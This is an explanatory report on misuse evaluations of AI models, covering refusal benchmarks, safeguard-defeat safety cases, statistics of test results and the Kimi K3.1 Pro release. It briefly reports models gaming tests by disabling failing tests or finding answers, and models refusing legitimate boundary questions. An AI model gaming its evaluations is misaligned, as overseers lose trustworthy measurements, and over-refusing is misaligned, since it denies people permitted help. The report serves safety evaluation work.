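The International Network recommends checking AI judges against human grades on a representative sample of answers. Evaluators can then correct the score with a method called prediction-powered inference. In the simplest version, they measure the judge's average error on the human-graded answers and subtract it from the judge's average score for the whole test.

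Evaluators can also grade a model by its effect on the environment, for example by checking whether its software passes a set of tests or whether a laboratory procedure worked. These checks show the result but not how the model reached it. The International Network describes models that switch off failing tests, find solution files left in the test environment, or search for a benchmark's answers online. It recommends reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did, especially for failed runs and odd results. AI scanners can help with large numbers of transcripts, but people need to check a sample of the scanners' findings.

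Transcripts can also reveal broken tasks, which make a model look weaker than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) examined the airline part of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every AI agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often. They then gave two AI judges the full records and asked whether each result should count as correct.

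Reviewers found errors in 25 of 50 τ-Bench tasks. Nine had inconsistent policies, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. τ-Bench doesn't measure misuse, but a hacking test can have the same faults. A developer who sees only the score can't tell whether the model failed because a task was broken or because it was too hard, and may take the failure as evidence of safety.

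### Refusals are not wrong answers

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 30% if evaluators count refusals as wrong answers and 75% if they leave refusals out. Neither figure measures its ability on the whole test, because it could have got anywhere from 30 to 90 right if it had answered every question. The 75% may be too high if the model refused the hardest questions, or too low if it refused ones it could easily answer.

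In ABC-Bench, for example, counting Claude Opus 4.6's refusals as zero would have reduced its score for designing DNA fragments from 100% to 42%, not far above the experts' 33%.

Evaluators who can't test a helpful-only version should report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They first have to find the refusals, which is harder in long runs, where a model may start a task and then stop. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which the International Network describes as a joint British and American government paper, shows how to build an automated refusal scanner and use it on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, before interpreting the scores. Evaluators also need to check the scanner, because searching for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss a deliberately vague answer.

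A model's willingness to answer may depend little on how dangerous the question is. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI developed it with CAISSI and tested about 30 models on it. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

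Models usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dual-use. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit was low, but found no such pattern. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, which can't be measured just by asking a model questions.

### What counts as expert level

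Expert scores help readers interpret a model's score, but the comparison depends on who the experts were and how they worked. The same experts might score 30% in 15 minutes without tools and 55% in a day with their usual software. A model that scored 45% could then be reported as above or below "expert level", depending on which expert score was used.

Experts were at this kind of disadvantage in two of the tests described earlier. In the computer-based biology trial, they had less time than the novices, and in ABC-Bench, they had to solve design problems by programming.

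NIST recommends paying or otherwise motivating experts properly, and giving them all the relevant tools and online resources. Evaluators should also report the experts' backgrounds, the time they had and the guidance they received. A doctorate alone is weak evidence of expertise in the task. A plant geneticist and a virologist may both have doctorates in biology, but only the virologist's score is a good standard for virology problems.

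The number of experts matters too. Suppose five experts average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average expert runs from about 11% to 49%, so the model's 45% is not clearly better. With 30 experts and the same spread, the interval would be about 24% to 36%, and the model's score would be clearly higher.

A weak baseline exaggerates a claim that a model has reached expert level, but a baseline can also be too strong. If a developer compares its model with the world's best specialists and reports that it is "below expert level", that can give false reassurance, because the model might still outperform every scientist an attacker could realistically recruit.

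### Questions the model has seen before

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions or answers. Suppose it has seen 30 of 100 questions and answers 90% of those correctly, but only 40% of the others. Its total score is 55%, which is 15 points higher than its score on the questions it hadn't seen. Evaluators can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the two sets.

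An inflated score on a misuse test errs on the side of caution if the developer only wants to know whether the score is low. But when the developer compares a new model with a reference model, an inflated reference score can hide an increase in capability. If an older model scored 55% partly from memory and a new model scores 55% without having seen any of the questions, the new model is more capable, but the test shows no difference.

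Keeping test questions private reduces the problem. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they become good at the particular test. Scale therefore withheld DualChem's data. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, though its first tasks involve image analysis.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones. Evaluators who test a model on its developer's computers also have to send the questions there, so the questions may not stay fully secret. Evaluators can ask the developer not to keep the questions, and can replace some of them for each new release.

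A model with internet access may also look up the answers during the test. For this reason, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the AI 800-2 draft treats whether to allow access as a particularly consequential decision. Removing access prevents lookups but makes the test less realistic, as it does in the cyber evaluations.

Evaluators can also overfit to a test themselves. If they try 50 prompts on the same questions and report the best result, some of the gain may come from luck. The International Network calls using the same questions to tune prompts and to compute the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, improving the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions, and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

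That split doesn't suit a small test. With 40 puzzles, only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score. If the model solved five out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 24% to 76%. The International Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more. Evaluators could instead develop their methods on different puzzles and keep all 40 for the final score.

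### When every run fails

Zero successes can look like proof that a model can't do a task, but a small number of runs leaves a lot of room for doubt. Suppose the model's true success rate is p and each run is independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, evaluators look for the value of p that would make so many failures only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

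p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in every 20 such tests. To bring the bound down to 5%, evaluators can put p = 0.05 into the first equation and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

They therefore need 59 runs without a success. The table gives the bound for other numbers of runs.

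| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

When all runs fail and there are more than about 20 of them, 3 divided by the number of runs is nearly equal to the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate. For ten failures in ten runs, some evaluators report 31% instead of 26% because they use the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. Both figures are upper limits rather than estimates, since a model that could never do the task would also fail all ten runs.

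Whether a 5% bound is low enough depends on the attacker. If a model's true success rate is 5%, someone who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a success has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators should therefore decide what rate would worry them before choosing the number of runs. The International Network recommends choosing the number of questions with a power analysis, which calculates how likely a test is to detect an effect of a given size.

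### Repeated runs and the wider class of tasks

The calculation above concerns one task. Evaluators often combine several, for example by running a model six times on each of ten hacking puzzles. If the model fails all 60 runs, the formula gives a bound of just under 5%, which is valid only if the runs are independent.

Runs on the same puzzle usually aren't independent evidence about other puzzles. A model that doesn't know a particular technique will probably fail every time it needs that technique. Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective number of runs:

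effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of runs per puzzle, and r is the correlation between results on the same puzzle. If r is 0.5, the 60 runs are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 16%. If r is 1, they are equivalent to only ten, and the bound is 26% again. The method is rough for a test with no successes, because evaluators can't estimate r when every result is the same. They have to assume a value or take one from similar tests.

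More runs on the same ten puzzles therefore give a more precise result for those ten, but new puzzles show more about hacking in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included.

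Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles. It solves 20 of them every time and never solves the rest. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with almost no uncertainty, because another ten attempts would probably give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%, because another 40 puzzles might include more or fewer of the kind it can solve. An evaluator who treated the 400 attempts as independent would report an interval of 45% to 55%, which is too narrow for a claim about puzzles in general.

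Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three general benchmarks. According to NIST's summary in *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A misuse evaluation usually needs generalized accuracy, since attackers won't ask the benchmark's questions.

NIST's preferred analysis, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but it makes more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, their results were fairly consistent for each question but varied more between questions, while on the other, repeated attempts varied more.

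That difference determines whether an attacker gains anything from repeated attempts. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, argues that evaluators should always run each task several times to measure the difference. The researchers object that the NIST draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times.

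Keller and colleagues' estimates also support the earlier doubt about rule-out tests, that tasks experts consider easy may not be easy for models. On a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models, though the labels may have been wrong for people too.

No statistical method can make an unrepresentative benchmark representative. If designers choose puzzles because they are easy to grade, the confidence interval applies only to puzzles of that kind. The AI 800-2 draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and, as Smith puts it, not "overgeneralizing benchmark outcomes beyond their intended scope". A developer can follow this advice by naming the class of tasks its test represents and explaining how it chose the questions.

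### Averages and top performers

Even an accurate average score may be a poor measure of misuse risk. Suppose 50 novices write plans with model A and another 50 with model B, and a plan needs 80 points to have a realistic chance of working. With model A, everyone scores 30. With model B, 45 people score 20 and five score 90, for an average of 27. Model A has the higher average, but only novices using model B write plans that could realistically work.

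The same problem arises when evaluators combine several attempts by one model. If a model has an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt, its average is 30%. It succeeds at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, but in a majority of the five only 16% of the time. The 83% figure is relevant if an attacker can recognise a success. Someone who instead trusts the most common of five answers would be right closer to 16% of the time. Their rate could be higher if the wrong answers differ, because the right answer could then be the most common without being a majority.

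The International Network recommends using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. For misuse, the worst case for the public is the model's best performance. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* quotes similar advice from the NIST draft, that high-stakes assessments may focus on "best- or worst-case behavior".

The highest score in a group is a poor measure of how much a model helps. The best of 100 people will usually score higher than the best of ten, even if the model gives both groups the same help. Top scores are also more likely to contain grading errors in the participant's favour. Evaluators can reduce both problems by comparing the share of people who pass a threshold set in advance, and by having new graders mark every plan close to that threshold.

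## From the bare model to the deployed product

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards before a capability test, because they want to know what the model can do. UK AISI and CAISI did this with the closed American models they compared with Kimi K3 in July 2026, although the public versions of those models have safeguards. The scores are a fair guide to each model's ability, but they overestimate how much help most criminals would get from the closed products. The size of the difference depends on the safeguards and on how the developer releases the model.

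### Four ways to release a model

A developer can offer the same model as a chat service, as a programming interface (API) that customers connect their own software to, as a service for vetted customers only, or as weights that anyone can download. The developer keeps a different amount of control in each case, so evaluators have to measure different things.

| Form of release | What the developer still controls | What evaluators need to measure |
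|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Instructions, tools, screening of requests and answers, accounts | How long it takes to get real help from the complete product |
| API | Screening and accounts, but not the customer's software | The same, with a scaffold that the attacker could build |
| Vetted customers only | Who gets access, and monitoring of what they do | How hard it is to get or steal an approved account, and what help the account then gives |
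| Downloadable weights | Nothing, once people have copies | What a skilled group could do with the model after removing its safeguards |

API customers can send thousands of requests automatically, so a test of the chat service may understate what they could do. A developer may reasonably loosen the safeguards for a vetted virologist who needs answers that the public shouldn't get. The remaining risk then depends largely on the vetting. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) warn in *BioTIER* that approved users may share their credentials, and that checking someone's identity doesn't establish their intent. Carter and Butchello (2026) argue in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that vetting also gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use specialised biology software once they have access.

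Anthropic used two of these forms in 2026. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says the company's early release of one model to selected companies and government agencies gave defenders time to find and protect exposed systems. Two months later Anthropic released a related model, Fable, to the public, and officials worried that people would get around its safeguards. The safeguards mattered much more in the public release because anyone could try to defeat them.

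GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major form of deployment rather than once per model. SecureBio asks developers for two versions of a model before release, one as close as possible to the product and one without safety filters or safety training. Comparing them can show how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

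### What a safeguard evaluation has to specify

People can defeat safeguards, so a safeguard evaluation should measure how much time, skill and money this takes. The result means little unless the evaluators state what they asked the testers to achieve, who the testers were, and what counted as success.

Testers who are asked to make the model produce anything harmful may stop once they get a paragraph that no attacker could use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), experts instead write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need to know, and testers try to get useful answers to as many as they can.

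The testers should have at least as much skill, time, money and information about the safeguards as the attackers in the threat profile. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them well for success, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company.

Testers should count an attempt as successful only if the answer would really help an attacker, and they should report how much effort it took to get. Suppose two products each refuse 99 of 100 harmful requests that people make directly, but skilled testers need two hours to get a useful answer from the first and three weeks from the second. Only the second would seriously delay an attacker. Clymer and colleagues also grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards), because an answer that gets past the safeguards may still be too vague to use.

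### Turning testers' effort into an estimate of attacks

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, covers an imaginary AI assistant that could give dangerous help if it had no safeguards. The attackers in the example are individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, each of whom spends more than two weeks on an attempt. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one way, though not the only one, to turn the results of safeguard tests into risk assessments that developers can act on.

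The developer first plots, for each tester, the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent defeating safeguards. Because real account bans would keep interrupting this test, the developer lets testers continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that testers can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

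Experts estimate most of the other numbers: how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they persist, how much damage a successful attack causes, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it.

An equation combines the two sets of estimates:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

r is the number of requests an attacker has made, Q is the number he makes per day when nothing blocks him, and E(r) is the extra time he needs to get r requests past the safeguards. p_pre and p_post give his chance of success after a given time with the unprotected and the protected assistant, respectively. The equation assumes that safeguards only delay the attacker, so he eventually gets the same help unless he gives up first.

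If each request takes a malicious user one day with the unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards adds two days, then in 90 days he gets only as far as he would have in 30 without them. The table applies this to 100 attempts a year, using invented figures.

| Time before giving up | Attempts per year | Chance of success with no assistant | With unprotected assistant | With protected assistant |
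|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 270 days | 10 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.8** | **7.2** | **1.6** |

The unprotected assistant would add 6.4 successful attacks a year (7.2 − 0.8). The protected one adds 0.8 (1.6 − 0.8), so the safeguards remove seven-eighths of the added risk. Multiplying the number of added attacks by the damage per attack gives the expected added harm.

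### Which assumptions carry the result

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious. In the invented example, two of the assumptions make a large difference.

This estimate holds the number of attempts fixed. If the assistant's reputation attracted twice as many attackers, the expected number of successes would be 3.2 instead of 1.6, and the added risk would triple from 0.8 to 2.4. The testers' results can't show whether this would happen, because they measure only how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

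The calculation also treats each attempt as independent, although attackers can share what they learn. If one person publishes a method that defeats the safeguards on any request, the delay disappears for everyone and the added risk rises eightfold, to 6.4. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately and find that risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level after such a method appears, because attackers still need time to finish their work. The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves a margin. Both periods are illustrative. The argument fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

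The added risk also depends on the experts' guess about how long people persist. In the table, the ten most persistent people account for 1.0 of the 1.6 successes. If 20 people persisted for 270 days and only 20 stopped at 90, the added risk would rise by half, to 1.2.

The equation can also overstate the benefit of safeguards. Suppose each request takes eight extra days instead of two. After 270 days, the attacker has got only as far as he would have in 30 days with the unprotected assistant, so his chance of success is 2%, compared with 5% without any assistant. The calculation implies that releasing the assistant prevents attacks, but only because it assumes that attackers keep struggling with the safeguards instead of returning to ordinary sources. A developer can correct this by using the chance of success with no assistant as a minimum.

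Several of the safety case's claims, including that the requests are representative and that the estimates are cautious, rest only on expert assessment. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that if developers make every input cautious, the result may exaggerate the danger and burden companies unnecessarily. The method still helps developers find out what a decision depends on. If doubling the number of attempts would change the decision, more testing of the safeguards won't settle it.

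### Refusal benchmarks

Many comparisons between models rely on refusals, because few developers can employ skilled testers continuously. BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio published in July 2026, has 542 biology questions written by experts. Models should refuse 398 of them when general users ask and answer the other 144, some of which come close to dangerous subjects. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models each question ten times.

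Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous questions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused almost a quarter of the questions it should have answered, mostly ones close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. A benchmark without harmless questions would have missed these mistaken refusals.

In July, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models they had first tested in May. The table shows how many of the dangerous questions each model refused.

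| | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

None of Gemini's refusals came from an API filter in May, but almost all of them did in July. A refusal rate therefore applies only to a product on a particular date, and a developer who changes a filter needs to test again.

Strict refusals in one product may also achieve little if attackers can use another. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, so someone refused by Claude could ask DeepSeek instead. Claude's safeguards are still worth having, because a more capable model may give better answers. BioTIER can't show whether its answers are better, since it measures whether a model gave the requested information, not whether the information was correct or useful.

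For that reason, Marshall and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on access to information. The bound applies only to people who ask a question directly. The benchmark doesn't include attempts to defeat safeguards, long conversations or languages other than English, any of which might produce more answers.

### Uplift under different access conditions

When a customer builds a product on someone else's model, the provider may refuse a request, and the customer's own filter may block or edit the answer. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) separates the effects of these two safeguards using pairs of similar biology questions, one harmless and one risky. He calculates selectivity as the share of risky questions that the safeguards act on minus the share of harmless ones, so a system that blocks everything scores zero.

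Mahato tested six combinations of model and filter on new answers, and two met his criteria. Both used Claude Opus, whose refusals alone gave a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points. Adding a filter lowered this by 4.3 points in one combination and did not change it in the other. A company that looked only at the final result might have credited its filter with protection that came from Anthropic's safeguards, and could have lost nearly all of it by switching to another model.

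In a test on 104 new pairs, both combinations still distinguished risky questions from harmless ones, but interfered with too many harmless ones. The upper confidence bounds on the rate of interference with harmless questions were 52% and 41%, above the 20% limit Mahato had set.

Mahato's study uses "uplift" to mean changes in benchmark results between access conditions, not improvements in people's performance, and he states that he has no evidence of a reduction in biological risk. He also tried to use AI judges to check what information remained in the answers after filtering, but none passed his reliability tests. A human trial could measure the effect on people more directly by giving one group the public product, another the same model without safeguards, and a third only the internet. Active Site's laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, so it couldn't show how much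 those classifiers would have reduced the help participants got.

### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own computers, where nobody screens requests or bans accounts, and can train it to stop refusing. The developer can't recall the copies, so it can't make the safety case's promise to fix problems within a month. The released version's refusals reveal little about the risk of misuse, which is why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before testing it.

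A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model itself, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capability limitation. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company released the model in its apps and API in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily as Moonshot increased its training. The company traced the rise to security material in the training data and to security tasks in later training. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

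Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to gain the ability to run any code it likes. It succeeds if it manages this within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
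|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro isolates the effect of the removed material. The released version failed twice as often, on 19% of tasks rather than 9.5%, but it still solved about four in five. General programming skill apparently provides much of what a model needs for this kind of hacking.

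The difference may matter even less to a patient attacker. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a score of 81% within three attempts would imply a success rate of about 43% per attempt. The released model would then reach 89% in four attempts and 94% in five, so an attacker could make up for the removals with one or two more tries. Extra attempts would help less if the model lacks a skill that some tasks require, and Moonshot could check this by publishing results for each task. An attacker with suitable data might also restore some of the lost skill through further training, so the released version's score isn't an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve with it.

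The drop from 90.5% to 81% is relative to a model that Moonshot never published, so it doesn't measure marginal risk. The release scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3. It scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's downloadable model, which suggests little added risk on this test for attackers who could already use that model.

Moonshot chose a different standard. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. But closed models are a weak baseline for judging the risk of open weights, because their developers can screen requests and ban users. A downloadable model that is slightly less capable than a closed one with these protections could still give criminals much more help. It could also help defenders.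 Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

On 8 December 2026, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported results on three new practice networks with stronger security measures. K3.1 Pro was the first downloadable model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither model finished the hardest network. So even with the removals, K3.1 Pro reached the level that the best closed models had reached five months before its weights came out. UK AISI regards this interval as advance notice of when such abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections.

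## Turning results into a decision to deploy

A developer that has tested a model and its safeguards still has to decide whether to deploy it. Ziosi and colleagues separate estimating how likely and severe the harm would be from judging whether that risk is acceptable. Better tests improve the estimate, but they can't determine how much risk a company may impose on everyone else.

### From cheap tests to a release plan

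NIST advises developers to work out, before they have any results, which safeguards each dangerous capability would require. Once they have a model to test, they start with inexpensive tests that could rule out a dangerous capability. If those tests don't rule it out, they run more expensive ones, such as long tasks or human trials, and compare the results with a threshold they set in advance.

The cheap tests can raise many false alarms but should miss very few dangerous models. A false alarm only leads to another test, which may correct it, whereas nobody looks again at a dangerous model that the cheap test has cleared. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a cheap test flags 19 of them along with 40 of the 80 safe ones. Evaluators then need to run the more expensive tests on 59 models instead of 100, and have missed one dangerous model. A test that flagged only five safe models but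 missed eight dangerous ones would be much worse, even though it would save more money.

If the developer is still concerned after the more expensive tests, it adds safeguards and estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those safeguards and the planned form of release. If that risk is still too high, NIST suggests considering further safeguards, a more limited release, or a delay to get a more reliable estimate. A limited release can also provide evidence about how people use the model, but it is only appropriate if it doesn't pose a serious risk itself.

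### Thresholds and the margin of safety

A threshold is useful only if it comes with a commitment to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal commitment as an if-then rule: if a model reaches a stated level of danger, the safeguards must reach a stated level of strength, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment.

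Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The policies' thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and many policies said only that the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing.

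The scores apply to documents rather than conduct, and they depend on the reviewers' judgement. A company with a vague policy might still make careful decisions, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept its commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may encourage companies to make fewer and vaguer commitments.

A developer should also leave a margin of safety by setting the threshold below the score at which it expects a model to become dangerous. Suppose experts think that score is 60% on some test. If prompts and tools that people discover after release could add 10 points, and the measured score is uncertain by another 5, the developer should act at 45%. Goldstein and Sastry suggest basing the margin on how much fine-tuning and similar improvements raise a model's performance.

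NIST recommends a larger margin when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. The margin should also be larger for a model with open weights, because the developer can't tighten the safeguards after release. But a larger margin leads the developer to restrict more harmless models.

### Absolute and relative claims

A developer can defend a release with an absolute claim, such as that the model can't give a novice enough help to make a weapon, or with a relative claim that the model is no more dangerous than one already in use.

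An absolute claim justifies release when the model falls short of the threshold by more than the margin of safety, or when tests of the safeguards show that attackers couldn't get the dangerous help in practice. A developer needs this kind of claim whenever its new model is clearly more capable than anything already deployed.

Relative claims are easier to support, because a faulty question or a weak scaffold usually affects both the new model and the reference model. Developers can also draw on experience, and NIST suggests comparing test results with what people have actually done with the reference model. But a relative claim justifies release only if the reference model's risk is known and acceptable, and the new model will have similar users and safeguards at least as strong.

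Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 shows why the form of release matters. It concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Anthropic's most capable model, presumably Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. Being less capable than a restricted model is not enough to justify a public release. In July, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, a model already available to the public, and judged Opus 5 no more capable overall. This comparison was more suitable, but Anthropic used it mainly to assess whether Opus 5 itself would misbehave. An overall comparison would be too broad for assessing misuse, because a model can be weaker on average but better at one dangerous skill.

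A relative claim also needs more evidence than the lack of a significant difference. Suppose a new model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and the reference model answers 52. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the new model scoring about 11 points worse to 17 points better.

As with marginal risk, small increases can add up if each model is judged against the previous one. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 calls this a "frog-boiling effect". For this reason, Anthropic treated a score close to the previous model's on one test of creative biology as only weak evidence of safety. For its weapons threshold, it instead used a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023.

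### What a reassuring result is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often dangerous models also pass. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so the chance of danger before testing is 20%. If the test passes 90% of the 800 safe models, 720 of them pass.

If the test catches 60% of the dangerous models, the other 80 pass as well. The chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is:

80 / (80 + 720) = 10%

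If the test catches 90%, only 20 dangerous models pass, and the chance falls to:

20 / (20 + 720) ≈ 2.7%

Passing the same test is weaker evidence of safety for a more capable model. If the chance of danger before testing were 50%, a pass would lower it to 31% with the weaker test and 10% with the stronger one. A developer that keeps using the same tests as its models improve should therefore become less confident in each pass.

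A second test helps only if it can detect dangerous models that the first one missed. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and two independent tests each detect 60% of dangerous models. Passing both would reduce that chance to about 4.7%. If both tests miss the same models, for instance because the evaluators use the same poor scaffold, passing the second adds little evidence of safety.

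These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows what share of dangerous models a real misuse evaluation would catch. Few models are known to be dangerous, so evaluators have little to check their tests against. The calculation is still useful because it requires developers to state how much they trust the test.

Whether 10% or 2.7% is low enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let M be the cost of releasing a dangerous model, F the cost of restricting a safe one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. If restrictions prevent the harm completely, the developer should restrict the model when:

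p × M > (1 − p) × F

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is about 9%. A pass on the stronger test is then enough to justify releasing the model, but a pass on the weaker one is not. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the limit is about 2%, and neither pass is enough.

False alarms can keep a useful model from biologists working on vaccines and engineers trying to secure their software. But a developer can lift a restriction once it has better evidence, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack or recall published weights. The developer loses sales when it restricts a safe model, while the public suffers most of the harm from a dangerous one, so a developer that considers only its own losses will tolerate too much risk.

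### Claude Opus 4 and the trial behind its safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stronger protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Its main evidence from human participants was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

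| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

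That caution was justified. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, and the average of a group of ten can easily be off by three points. The upper limit could not have been reached, because with a baseline of 25%, even perfect scores in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. The trial therefore couldn't show by this measure that the model was dangerous, although it could fail to reassure Anthropic.

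According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described performance with Opus 4 as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. The gap between 25% and 63% supports his comparison with Google search. But every participant also made critical errors, so the plans, though better, were not workable.

The other tests gave conflicting results:

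| Test | Result for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, best of five attempts | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 reassuring, above 0.8 worrying |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the expert average | The expert average, 22.1% |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening | No complete success | A workable design that evades several screening methods |

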